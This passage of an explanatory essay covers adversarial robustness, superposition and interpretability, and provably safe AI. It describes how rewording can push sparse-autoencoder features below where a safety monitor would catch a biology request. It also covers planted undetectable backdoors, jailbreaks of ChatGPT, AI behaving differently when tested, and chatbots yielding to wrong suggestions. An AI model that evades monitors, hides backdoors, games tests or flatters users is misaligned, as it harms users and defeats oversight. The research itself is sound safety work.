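Their own experiments show how far this is from a practical training method. To classify a new picture, the ideal classifier would need access to every possible picture of a dog or cat, but training provides only a sample. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network scored 93.81% on unaltered pictures and 0% under attack, while the most robust one scored 84.46% and 48.58%. *Dropout*, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting, raised the second network's scores to 84.69% and 52.32%. That supports their view that better training would help, but most of the gap between accuracy on unaltered pictures and accuracy under attack remained.

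The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues also weakens the separation argument. A picture of a horse may be far from every picture of another class in the dataset and still be within 8/255 of something that people wouldn't call a horse. Yang and colleagues had acknowledged that the theorem concerns all possible pictures, while they had measured only those in the dataset.

I think the reply rebuts the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict on real images, because nobody has shown that CIFAR-10 resembles the invented task. But it doesn't show that the conflict will disappear. Tsipras and colleagues had already pointed out that standard networks may rely on fragile evidence even where a better classifier exists, and Bunzel's figures show that developers were still giving up accuracy for robustness years later.

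### Robust learning can need more data

A network may also lack robustness because it was trained on too few examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) calculates how many examples robustness requires in another simple task.

Each example is a list of $d$ numbers. A fixed pattern, with entries of about 1 or −1, represents one class, and the same pattern with its signs reversed represents the other. Noise of about $d^{1/4}$ per entry obscures the pattern. A learner still needs only one labelled example, which it uses as its weights, to classify at least 99% of new ones correctly. Nearly all of these weights are badly wrong, but their errors are random and mostly cancel when the learner adds up the evidence from all the entries.

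An attacker can make the errors add up instead, as in the CIFAR-10 calculation above. If the learner averages $n$ examples, each weight is still wrong by about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. An attacker who can move every entry by $\epsilon$ gains about $\epsilon d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ per entry, while the true pattern contributes about 1. To keep the attacker's gain below that, the learner needs roughly

$$n \ge \epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

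examples. When the number of entries quadruples, this requirement doubles, although a single example is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, robust accuracy is close to 50%, which a classifier could reach by always giving the same answer. Their formulas contain unspecified constants, so they don't give the number of images needed in a real dataset.

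The requirement also depends on the kind of data. In a second task, every entry is exactly 1 or −1, so a classifier can first round each number to the nearer value. This erases any small change, and one example is again enough. MNIST digits are close to this case because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Rounding alone made an MNIST network almost as robust to moderate changes as the best networks of the time.

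Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 that resisted attacks on almost all its training images but correctly classified only 47% of attacked test images. They suggested that the dataset might be too small, and researchers have since trained networks on far more images, many of them synthetic.

### How large a robust network has to be

Mądry and colleagues noticed that robust networks had to be large. Their smallest networks could learn to classify unaltered pictures, but when trained against a strong attack they gave the same answer for every picture. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves a theorem that may explain this.

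The theorem is about smoothness, measured by a function's *Lipschitz constant*, the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input moves. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "dog", −1 for "cat" and 0 at the boundary. If its Lipschitz constant is 1, an attacker has to move the input a distance of at least 1 to bring a confident "dog" to the boundary. With a constant of 55, a distance of 1/55 might be enough.

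Suppose a network with $p$ parameters learns from $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each, and fits their labels more closely than the noise in the labels would justify. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant must then be at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The proof starts with a single function, fixed before the data are drawn. If the function is smooth and the data have many dimensions $d$, its outputs cluster tightly around their average (this property of the data is the "isoperimetry" of the title), so it is very unlikely to match labels that are partly random. For a function with Lipschitz constant $L$, the chance of matching all $n$ labels is at most roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$. But a model with $p$ adjustable parameters can represent about $e^p$ noticeably different functions, and training can select any of them. The chance that at least one fits is at most about $e^{\,p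 - nd/L^2}$, which is tiny unless $p$ is at least $nd/L^2$.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each. A network with one parameter per picture could in principle fit the labels, but its Lipschitz constant would be at least about 55. A network would need about 154 million parameters (50,000 × 3,072) to bring the constant down to about 1.

This figure is probably too high, because real pictures don't vary freely in 3,072 ways. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, for example. The *effective dimension* is, roughly, the number of independent ways the pictures vary. Bubeck and Sellke prove that it can replace $d$ for some well-behaved kinds of data and hope that this holds more widely. The network would need 1.5 million parameters if CIFAR-10's effective dimension were 30, and 15 million if it were 300.

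For MNIST, which has 784 pixels per image, Bubeck and Sellke considered effective dimensions between 15 and 150, which imply that a robust network needs between one and ten million parameters. In the experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that 10 to 100 billion parameters are needed, while the robust networks of 2021 had at most about a billion. They call these comparisons highly speculative.

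They are right to be careful. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the theorem with every constant filled in. For the theorem to apply with 99% probability to 50,000 examples with labels of 1 and −1, more than a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong. CIFAR-10's labels are much more accurate, since the best standard models agree with 99.5% of them. The full formula also divides the Lipschitz constant by at least 512, which reduces the 55 to about 0.1 and rules out hardly any network. Taken literally, the theorem gives no minimum size for a CIFAR-10 network, but it is better evidence for how the size should grow with the amount and complexity of the data. The isoperimetry assumption is less of a worry, because *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to data that don't satisfy it.

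Size alone doesn't make a network robust either. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with up to 316 million parameters, about twice the 154 million calculated above, and their best robust accuracy was 74%. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only the minimum size needed to fit the training data smoothly and doesn't guarantee robustness on new pictures. The theorem also applies only to networks that fit the noise in their labels, so a developer can avoid its size requirement by stopping training earlier.

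### From pixels to messages

The altered horse shows that even a limit of 8/255 permits some changes that it shouldn't. A sensible limit is much harder to find for text, because a language model's input is a series of tokens, and there is nothing halfway between "allow" and "refuse". Counting changed words doesn't solve this, since adding just the word "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, and a good paraphrase can keep the meaning even when every word is different.

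The mathematics of smoothing extends to discrete inputs such as text. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form of the guarantee that doesn't require continuous inputs or normally distributed noise, so a designer could replace words at random instead of adding noise to pixels. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) mentions certified protection against word substitution in text classifiers. For a sentence of 20 words with five acceptable options for each, such a certificate would cover about 95 trillion versions, but it wouldn't cover a version with an added word.

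People attacking a chatbot rarely limit themselves to synonyms. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) tests models with a further message that suggests a wrong answer. SmolLM3-3B, a small model, answered 68.5% of the questions correctly at first, but switched from every correct answer when the message explicitly suggested a wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model since replaced by newer ones, started at 95.3% and resisted 95.3% of the wrong suggestions. Accuracy predicted resistance poorly, as it does for image models.

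Unlike an altered pixel, though, a user's message may be correct, and a model should change its answer when someone points out a real mistake. *Wavering Oracles* therefore also scores selective updating, which means accepting good corrections while resisting bad ones. Gemma3-4B, another small model, scored below zero. The standard definition of robustness is wrong for conversation because a model that ignored everything it was told would get a perfect score.

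An AI agent, which carries out a task by taking a series of actions, reads web pages, files and the output of other programs, any of which an attacker may have written. If an agent reads 1,000 inputs and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false certificate, the chance of at least one false certificate is about 63%. At 100,000 noisy copies per input, certifying all 1,000 would also require 100 million runs of the model.

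An agent produces a series of actions rather than a single label that should stay the same. Two different series may both be acceptable, and a third may differ from them by one disastrous command. Proving that an agent is robust therefore requires specifying which actions are acceptable after which messages, and even a precise specification may not match what people need.

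## How interpretability and robustness depend on each other

Zhang and colleagues ask for one theory that would make AI both explainable and robust, treating the two goals as a single problem. Randomised smoothing gives some reason to doubt that they are, since it certifies that a network's answers are robust without explaining anything about the network. Still, networks may be fragile and hard to interpret for the same reason. Researchers have looked for a common cause in the patterns in training data and in how networks store what they learn. They have also begun to ask whether explanations themselves are robust.

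### Patterns that predict well and mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are fragile because they learn real patterns that people don't notice. They use "feature" for any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the label $y$ is 1 or −1, the feature's usefulness is

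$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,],$$

which can be at most 1. A *non-robust feature* is useful on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can push its usefulness below zero with permitted changes.

The invented task of Tsipras and colleagues, from the previous section, contains both kinds. Its strong entry has a usefulness of 0.90, which falls only to 0.84 when an attacker can move every entry by 0.06. The scaled average of the 10,000 weak entries has a usefulness of 0.95, but the same attacker reduces it to −0.95. Training only for accuracy does not favor the strong entry over this average.

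Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real pictures contain such features by building a training set in which nothing else could help a network classify ordinary pictures. They used a fixed rule to choose a different class for each picture, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They altered the dog picture very slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

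A network that had learned from the visible content would have called dogs cats and got nearly everything wrong. The new network got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures right, where guessing would get 10%. In another version, the researchers chose the new class at random, so that the visible content was uninformative but not misleading:

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
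|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The scores with the fixed rule are the lowest but also the most convincing. The alterations might add faint traces of the new class's visible features, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a finding that this leakage can account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels. With the fixed rule, the visible content consistently points to the wrong answer, so a faint trace would have to outweigh it.

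In a reverse experiment, they rebuilt the training pictures to preserve only the features that a robust network used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with good robust accuracy, so at least part of the fragility comes from the data rather than the training method.

Some adversarial examples don't exploit non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones. It argues that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

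Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. A method that favours recognisable explanations would hide some of the evidence the network uses.

This goes a little further than the experiments. The definition of a non-robust feature refers to what an attacker can change and doesn't mention people. The experiments show that people don't see these patterns, but people can understand things they can't see, such as ultraviolet light. The experiments do imply that an explanation limited to visible things like ears and tails will leave out something that matters. Ilyas and colleagues also prove that robust training can make a classifier's gradients line up better with the real difference between two classes, but only for a simple model in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud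 of points.

### Five features in two dimensions

In *superposition*, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks, including one that has to store five features in two numbers. When all the features are active most of the time, the network keeps the two most important ones, at right angles, and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

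In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. The network reads a feature by projecting the two stored numbers onto that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 1, its reading is 1. Its two neighbours read 0.31 and the two features on the far side read −0.81, although all four are absent. These false readings are called *interference*. The network can remove them by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero. This also lowers feature 1's reading to 0.69, but a later layer can scale it back up. The arrangement works as long as few features are active at once.

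Superposition would explain why single units are so hard to interpret. Both units in the pentagon respond to several features. This is called polysemanticity, and it underlies Wentworth's complaint about wrong units.

An attacker can also exploit it. Suppose no feature is present, and an attacker raises the two neighbours of feature 1 by 0.2 each and lowers the two far features by 0.2 each. The interference produces a reading of 0.45 for feature 1, which gets past the filter even though the attacker did not change feature 1. With hundreds of features, each change could be much smaller.

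Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition appeared, and that it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to extend these findings to networks in practical use.

### What later tests confirmed

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. They trained 30 toy networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and varied how often the features were active, which changes how much superposition a network uses. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to adversarial examples, apart from a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. When they made the networks robust through adversarial training, superposition fell.

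The adversarially trained networks, though, were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so Gorton and Lewis conjecture that robustness also depends on how the features are arranged.

Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet18, an image network of practical size. Nobody has a method for changing superposition in such a network, so they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. They couldn't measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18 with different degrees of robustness. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, and say they can think of nothing else that would lower the reconstruction error.

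Another possibility is that the network keeps fewer features in proportionally fewer dimensions, which would also make it easier to rebuild but leave its features just as crowded.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which attack should succeed. Their toy network receives evidence for several classes, compresses it into fewer dimensions and picks the class with the most evidence. Let $v_i$ be the direction in which the network stores evidence for class $i$, and let $w_j$ and $w_k$ be the directions from which it reads classes $j$ and $k$. The most efficient way to change the answer from $j$ to $k$ is to alter the evidence for each class $i$ in proportion to

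$$v_i \cdot (w_k - w_j).$$

This is true because an alteration changes the difference between the two readings by its dot product with this list of numbers, and for alterations of a given length, that dot product is largest when the alteration points in the same direction as the list.

In the pentagon, where the storing and reading directions are the same, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the evidence for the five classes in the proportions −0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0 and −1.12. The largest changes are to classes 3 and 5, which are neither the original class nor the target. Suppose an input contains 0.5 units of evidence for class 1 and 0.3 for class 2. Raising the evidence for class 3 by 0.07 and lowering it for class 5 by 0.07 makes the network answer "class 2", with a reading of 0.53 for class 2 and 0.51 for class 1, even though the input still contains clearly more evidence for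 class 1.

The attacks that projected gradient descent found in the toy networks closely matched the formula, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded. So in this setting, superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and the vulnerability disappears without it.

The evidence from larger networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, a common type of image network, and checked whether attacks affected the uninvolved classes in the pattern that interference predicts. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. But the two-dimensional layer badly impaired the network, which classified only 58.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with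 89.3% for the ten-dimensional version. Attacks still succeeded on the ten-dimensional version, so something other than interference must make it vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

Even without a narrow layer, weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, can compress a network's representation into fewer dimensions. As the researchers increased the penalty, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A technique that developers use to prevent overfitting may therefore make a network easier to attack.

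### In the data or in the storage

Both accounts explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Ilyas and colleagues think the networks have learned the same non-robust features from similar data. Stevinson and colleagues think the networks have arranged their features in the same way. In their toy networks, 98% of attacks transferred when correlations in the data forced every network into the same arrangement, compared with 5% when the data did not constrain the arrangement.

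Gorton and Lewis reinterpret the mislabelled-pictures experiment. In their view, the alterations contain interfering combinations of useful features, which a new network can learn from. The experiment alone can't show which of the two readings is correct.

But neither cause can be the whole explanation, because each can occur without the other. A classifier for the task of Tsipras and colleagues can be a single weighted sum that stores only its estimate of the class. It has no superposition but is still fragile, because the weak entries are non-robust features of the data. In the pentagon, the evidence for classes 3 and 5 doesn't help decide between classes 1 and 2, so the attack doesn't exploit any useful feature of the data.

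*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network give up non-robust features, which reduces superposition because the network has fewer features to store. As evidence, it reports that the dropped features interfere with others more, on average, than those the network keeps. If this explanation is right, developers have a reason to expect robust networks to be easier to interpret.

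*Beyond Interpretability* (2024) found that on ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, representations in which each dimension stands for a single concept did better on robustness tests than ones whose dimensions mix several concepts. This goes against the common belief that making features readable worsens performance. The result doesn't show that readability caused the improvement, since the methods that produce such features may change other things as well.

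### Explanations that break under attack

A person who relies on an explanation needs to know whether it would still hold after a small change to the input. Léo Dana, in a post written during a 2023 research programme on AI alignment, argued that people don't trust interpretability tools because nobody has shown that they are robust. His examples include saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to a decision. They failed under simple transformations of the image that didn't affect the network. He wanted researchers to test the robustness of known circuits while they look for newer or more complex ones.

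An explanation could be "robust" because different methods agree on it or because a single method is consistent across related cases. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, distinguish the two and argue that consistency has to come first, since several methods can agree and all be wrong. They also say that consistency isn't enough. For example, a method that gave the same explanation for every input would be perfectly consistent.

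Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested sparse autoencoders, as well as *transcoders*, similar networks that imitate one of a model's processing blocks. If $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, a sparse autoencoder computes

$$\text{SAE}(h) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\phi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx h.$$

For GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, $h$ contains 768 numbers. The encoder weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ turn these into 24,576 scores, one per feature. The function $\phi$ sets most of the scores to zero, and the features with nonzero scores are active. The decoder weights $W_{\text{dec}}$ and offsets $b_{\text{dec}}$ rebuild the original 768 numbers from these scores as closely as possible.

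Ladner and Althoff paraphrased sentences from Wikipedia, either by replacing one word with a synonym or by having a language model rewrite the whole sentence. They compared the 20 most active features before and after. Their measure of overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists that share ten features have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. The results for sparse autoencoders in five model families were:

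| Model | One synonym, worst layer | One synonym, mean over layers | Full paraphrase, worst layer | Full paraphrase, mean over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The drops of 73% and 95% that Ladner and Althoff emphasise are the worst-layer figures for GPT-2. The other models did better, and GPT-2's transcoder had a worst-layer overlap of 0.70 after one synonym substitution.

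These figures also come from an attack on the model's activations, not from the paraphrases themselves. For each sentence, the researchers recorded the range of each activation value across its paraphrases, then let the attack choose any combination of values within those ranges. These combinations form a box with hundreds of dimensions, and most points in it may not correspond to any sentence.

The main example is a question about how someone could "culture" a laboratory sample. Four of the eight most active features on this sentence have labels related to biology, such as mould growth. Changing "someone" to "somebody" is one of the synonym swaps that define the box. The attack found a point inside the box where none of the four biological features is still among the eight most active. A safety monitor that relied on those features would miss the request at that point, but the example doesn't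 show that typing "somebody" would be enough to fool the monitor.

The researchers also chose words with many meanings to make the test hard. The table is best read as a warning about what an attacker with some control over the activations could do, not as a measure of how often explanations change in ordinary use.

### A certificate for an explanation

An attack shows only that the overlap can fall at least this far. To get a guarantee, Ladner and Althoff first define what it means for an autoencoder to stay close to the model. It is *$\delta$-equivalent* to the model on a set $\mathcal{H}$ of activations if

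$$\max_i \big|\tilde h_i - \text{SAE}(\tilde h)_i\big| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \tilde h \in \mathcal{H}.$$

No rebuilt number is off by more than $\delta$ anywhere in the set. This condition has the same form as the definition of a robust classifier, but it applies to an explanation.

Their program bounds the autoencoder's output for every input in the box. It calculates the lowest and highest possible score of each feature, bounds $\phi$ with straight lines and an error margin, and carries these bounds through to the rebuilt numbers. This gives a proven upper limit on the worst-case error, while an attack gives a lower limit. For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the proven $\delta$ was typically below 1. The results were much worse at deeper layers, where attacks also found larger errors, so the weakness of the proof method was not the only reason.

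They then retrained the autoencoder at layer 6 with an extra penalty on the size of this enclosure. The typical proven limit fell by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder was also sparser, with 14 active features on an average input instead of 74.

Even after the 90% reduction, the proven limit on the error was still about 50, while a typical box allowed the activations to move only 0.69 from its centre. The true worst error may be much smaller than this limit. With a much smaller box, of radius 0.01, retraining instead raised the limit from about 11 to 30.

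The same calculation proves that a feature stays among the top 20 at every point in the box if fewer than 20 other features can reach that feature's lowest possible score. Even after retraining, only two or three of the original 20 features passed this test. The others may also stay in the top 20, but this isn't proven.

Ladner and Althoff suggest that the explanations change partly because the model's behavior does. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases. If the model responds differently, a faithful explanation *should* change, and an autoencoder that kept showing the same features would be misleading. They give the extreme case of an autoencoder that always displays the same harmless features, which would have a perfect overlap of 1 whatever the model was doing. So an explanation needs to be close to the model as well as stable, and $\delta$-equivalence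 is meant to establish that closeness.

Each proof covers a single layer. The researchers derive the box at that layer from recorded activations and don't prove that every paraphrase of the original sentence ends up inside it. They propose to link the layers by showing that every output of one block falls within the next block's box, but at GPT-2's layer 6 the boxes are still about five times too small for that.

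### One theory or two?

So far, the proofs connecting the two fields apply only to classes with bell-shaped distributions, a linear toy network and single layers of a language model. The mislabelled-pictures experiment is strong evidence, though not proof, about image networks of practical size, and it concerns the data more than the networks' internal structure. Researchers have shown in toy networks that changing superposition changes robustness, but for ResNet18 and the vision transformers they have only indirect measurements and correlations.

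This shows that the two subjects are related, but not that they need a single theory. Interpretability also seems to depend on robustness more than the reverse. Developers can train a robust network, and even certify its answers, without knowing what its features mean. But anyone who uses features to catch dangerous requests needs to know how robust those features are when someone rewords a request to avoid detection. So far, the guarantee covers two or three features out of 20, in one layer of an old model.

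## Security and trust in deployed systems

A proof about two or three features in one layer of GPT-2 falls far short of a guarantee that a customer could rely on. To support a claim about a product with a theorem, a developer must define the threat model (which attackers the product must resist), write a *specification* (a precise statement of what the product must or must not do), and prove that a mathematical model of the product meets that specification. The developer must also show that the model matches the real product, and check this again after every update. The claim can fail at any of these steps even if the theorem is true.

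### A theorem about a hospital robot

Suppose a hospital buys a robot that delivers medicines. A neural network chooses its route and speed, and a short conventional program slows it down when somebody is too close. The robot moves at speed $v$, takes time $t$ to react, and then brakes at a constant rate $b$. If a person walks towards it at speed $w$ or less, the robot stops before they meet as long as they start out further apart than

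$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} + w\left(t + \frac{v}{b}\right).$$

The first two terms are the distance the robot covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the person can cover in that time. If the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and slows by 3 metres per second every second, and the person walks at 2 metres per second, the total is about 2.1 metres. The program therefore allows full speed only when nobody is within 2.1 metres. This theorem holds whatever the neural network does, but the hospital makes a broader claim when it tells its patients that the robot won't hurt anybody.

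The theorem is about the real distance, but the program relies on a sensor. An intruder who makes the sensor report an empty corridor can send the robot into people at full speed without making the theorem false. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) mention a similar gap in *Provably safe systems*, a manifesto for mathematically proven AI safety, though they use it to show how badly people protect critical infrastructure. They report that for 15 years the code that guarded US nuclear missiles against an unauthorised launch was 00000000. Even a proof that the lock opened only for the right code would not have stopped someone from guessing 00000000.

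The specification covers only collisions with people who approach from the front. A robot that blocks a fire exit or delivers the wrong medicine would still meet it. The developer can add rules for these cases, but some requirements, such as not frightening a confused patient, are hard to write as formulas. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), formal verification often can't deal with properties that depend on meaning.

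The proof is usually the most reliable part of a safety guarantee, because a computer can check every step. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, puts the checking program at just 300 lines of Python. But a proof may establish less than a product's advertising claims. For instance, certificates from randomised smoothing have a small chance of error, which the advertising may omit.

The match between model and world is much weaker. On a wet floor the brakes may work half as well, and a child may run at 4 metres per second. Either change raises the safe distance to about 3.5 metres, while the program still enforces 2.1. The formula is as true as before, but the numbers in it are wrong. The model can also leave out physics that matters. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical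 properties of the hardware. (One known attack reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring bits flip, which can't happen in the usual mathematical model of a memory.)

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how small mismatches accumulate. Suppose that at each step the chance that the model is wrong is at most $\epsilon$, whatever happened before. A system that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

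$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If $\epsilon$ is 1 in 10,000, this guarantee falls to 61% after 5,000 steps.

Finally, safety evidence can become outdated when a product changes. If the manufacturer installs better image software that needs 0.5 seconds to react, the safe distance rises to about 3.1 metres, and the old proof no longer applies. Evidence can also become outdated without any change to the product. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to self-driving cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

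### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want safety-critical AI to come with guarantees of the robot's kind, for much harder tasks. The paper has 17 authors, among them Tegmark, Omohundro and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A *guaranteed safe* system needs three components besides the AI itself. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model, either as a proof or as a limit on the probability of failure:

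$$\Pr\nolimits_{M}(\text{the system violates } S) \le p.$$

Here $M$ is the world model, $S$ the specification, and $p$ a level of risk that society should ideally choose by public deliberation.

The hospital robot has simple versions of all three. Its world model is the physics of braking plus a limit on walking speed, its specification is "no collisions", and its verifier is the algebra. The program that enforces the 2.1 metres acts as a *gatekeeper*, which lets the network's decisions through only when they pass the check. Dalrymple and colleagues can therefore treat the network as a black box, without a theory of how it computes, as long as they have a theory of everything it can affect.

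They grade each component by how much safety it would provide:

| Component | A low level | A middle level | The highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data (0) | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world (5) |
| Specification | Human judges' intuitions (1) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3) | Everything people might want, in every context (7) |
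| Verifier | Ad-hoc tests (1) | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states (5) | A proof short enough for people to read and check (10) |

In their view, a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the tester always knows how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, instead of predicting which one they will do, and requiring the proof to hold for every possibility. The robot's theorem does this by covering any walking speed up to 2 metres per second. But covering more possibilities makes the system more cautious. To cover running children too, a hospital must keep the robot slow whenever somebody is within 3.5 metres, so the robot would make very little progress on a crowded ward.

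They also want the system to check during operation whether the world model still fits. If the robot's sensors recorded somebody moving at 3 metres per second, a monitor would hand over to a simpler backup controller. Switching everything off isn't always an option, for example in a car on a motorway.

Tests can miss security flaws. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A future system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Inspection can miss flaws too. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that whoever trains a classifier can plant a hidden trigger that no feasible inspection will find, in some cases even with access to the weights and training data. A defender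 may still be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Goldwasser and three others on this approach. A gatekeeper would also offer protection, because it would hold a robot to the 2.1-metre rule even if the robot's network had a backdoor.

Dalrymple and colleagues also cite the history of bridges, reporting that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and that a deeper theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The figures support the value of theory, but they don't separate its effect from that of better materials and inspection. In this example, engineers were also building bridges before they had that deeper understanding.

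### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro claim that proof is the only way to guarantee that people can control artificial general intelligence. They argue that a system can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes. They imagine chips that run only programs with a proof of safety, and laboratory machines and drones that operate only when given such a proof.

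They also expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, because the insides of networks look too messy to verify. Networks would discover useful algorithms, mechanistic interpretability would help to extract them, and AI would rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof attached. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities, gives an example of what this rewriting might miss: a physicist can usually program a method for steering a rocket, but not the method by which they recognise their own mother. Many of the abilities people use neural networks for are of the second kind.

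Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that only proof can guarantee control is ambiguous. If a guarantee means a mathematical proof, the claim is true but uninformative. If the claim means that operators will lose control of every system without a proof, logic alone does not establish it. It also depends on their forecast that malicious AI will very likely find and exploit any weakness that no proof rules out. Eight months later, they and 15 co-authors published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which treats proof, testing and interpretability as parts of one portfolio.

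Critics doubt that anyone can write the world model. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that we have nothing like complete symbolic rules for physics, chemistry and biology, and that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, uses the example of DNA and estimates that the proposed proofs would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised.

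Dalrymple and colleagues answer Goertzel well by pointing out that current theories are accurate within known limits and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. On complexity, they reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least requires writing them down. That is fair, since a million test miles also prove little if traffic changes. They argue further that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because the AI's model might be an unreadable network, whereas a verifier needs one that people can audit. A guarantee also has to cover every route to harm, not just the one an attacker needs to predict.

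Specifying harm to humans is as difficult as modelling the world. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on facts about that person's life. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this calls for a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. The developer would then need interpretability, which the gatekeeper was supposed to make unnecessary. A simple substitute for measuring harm, such as the number of complaints, has the weakness Wentworth saw in approximate goals, because a system that optimises for it may just tell people what they want to hear.

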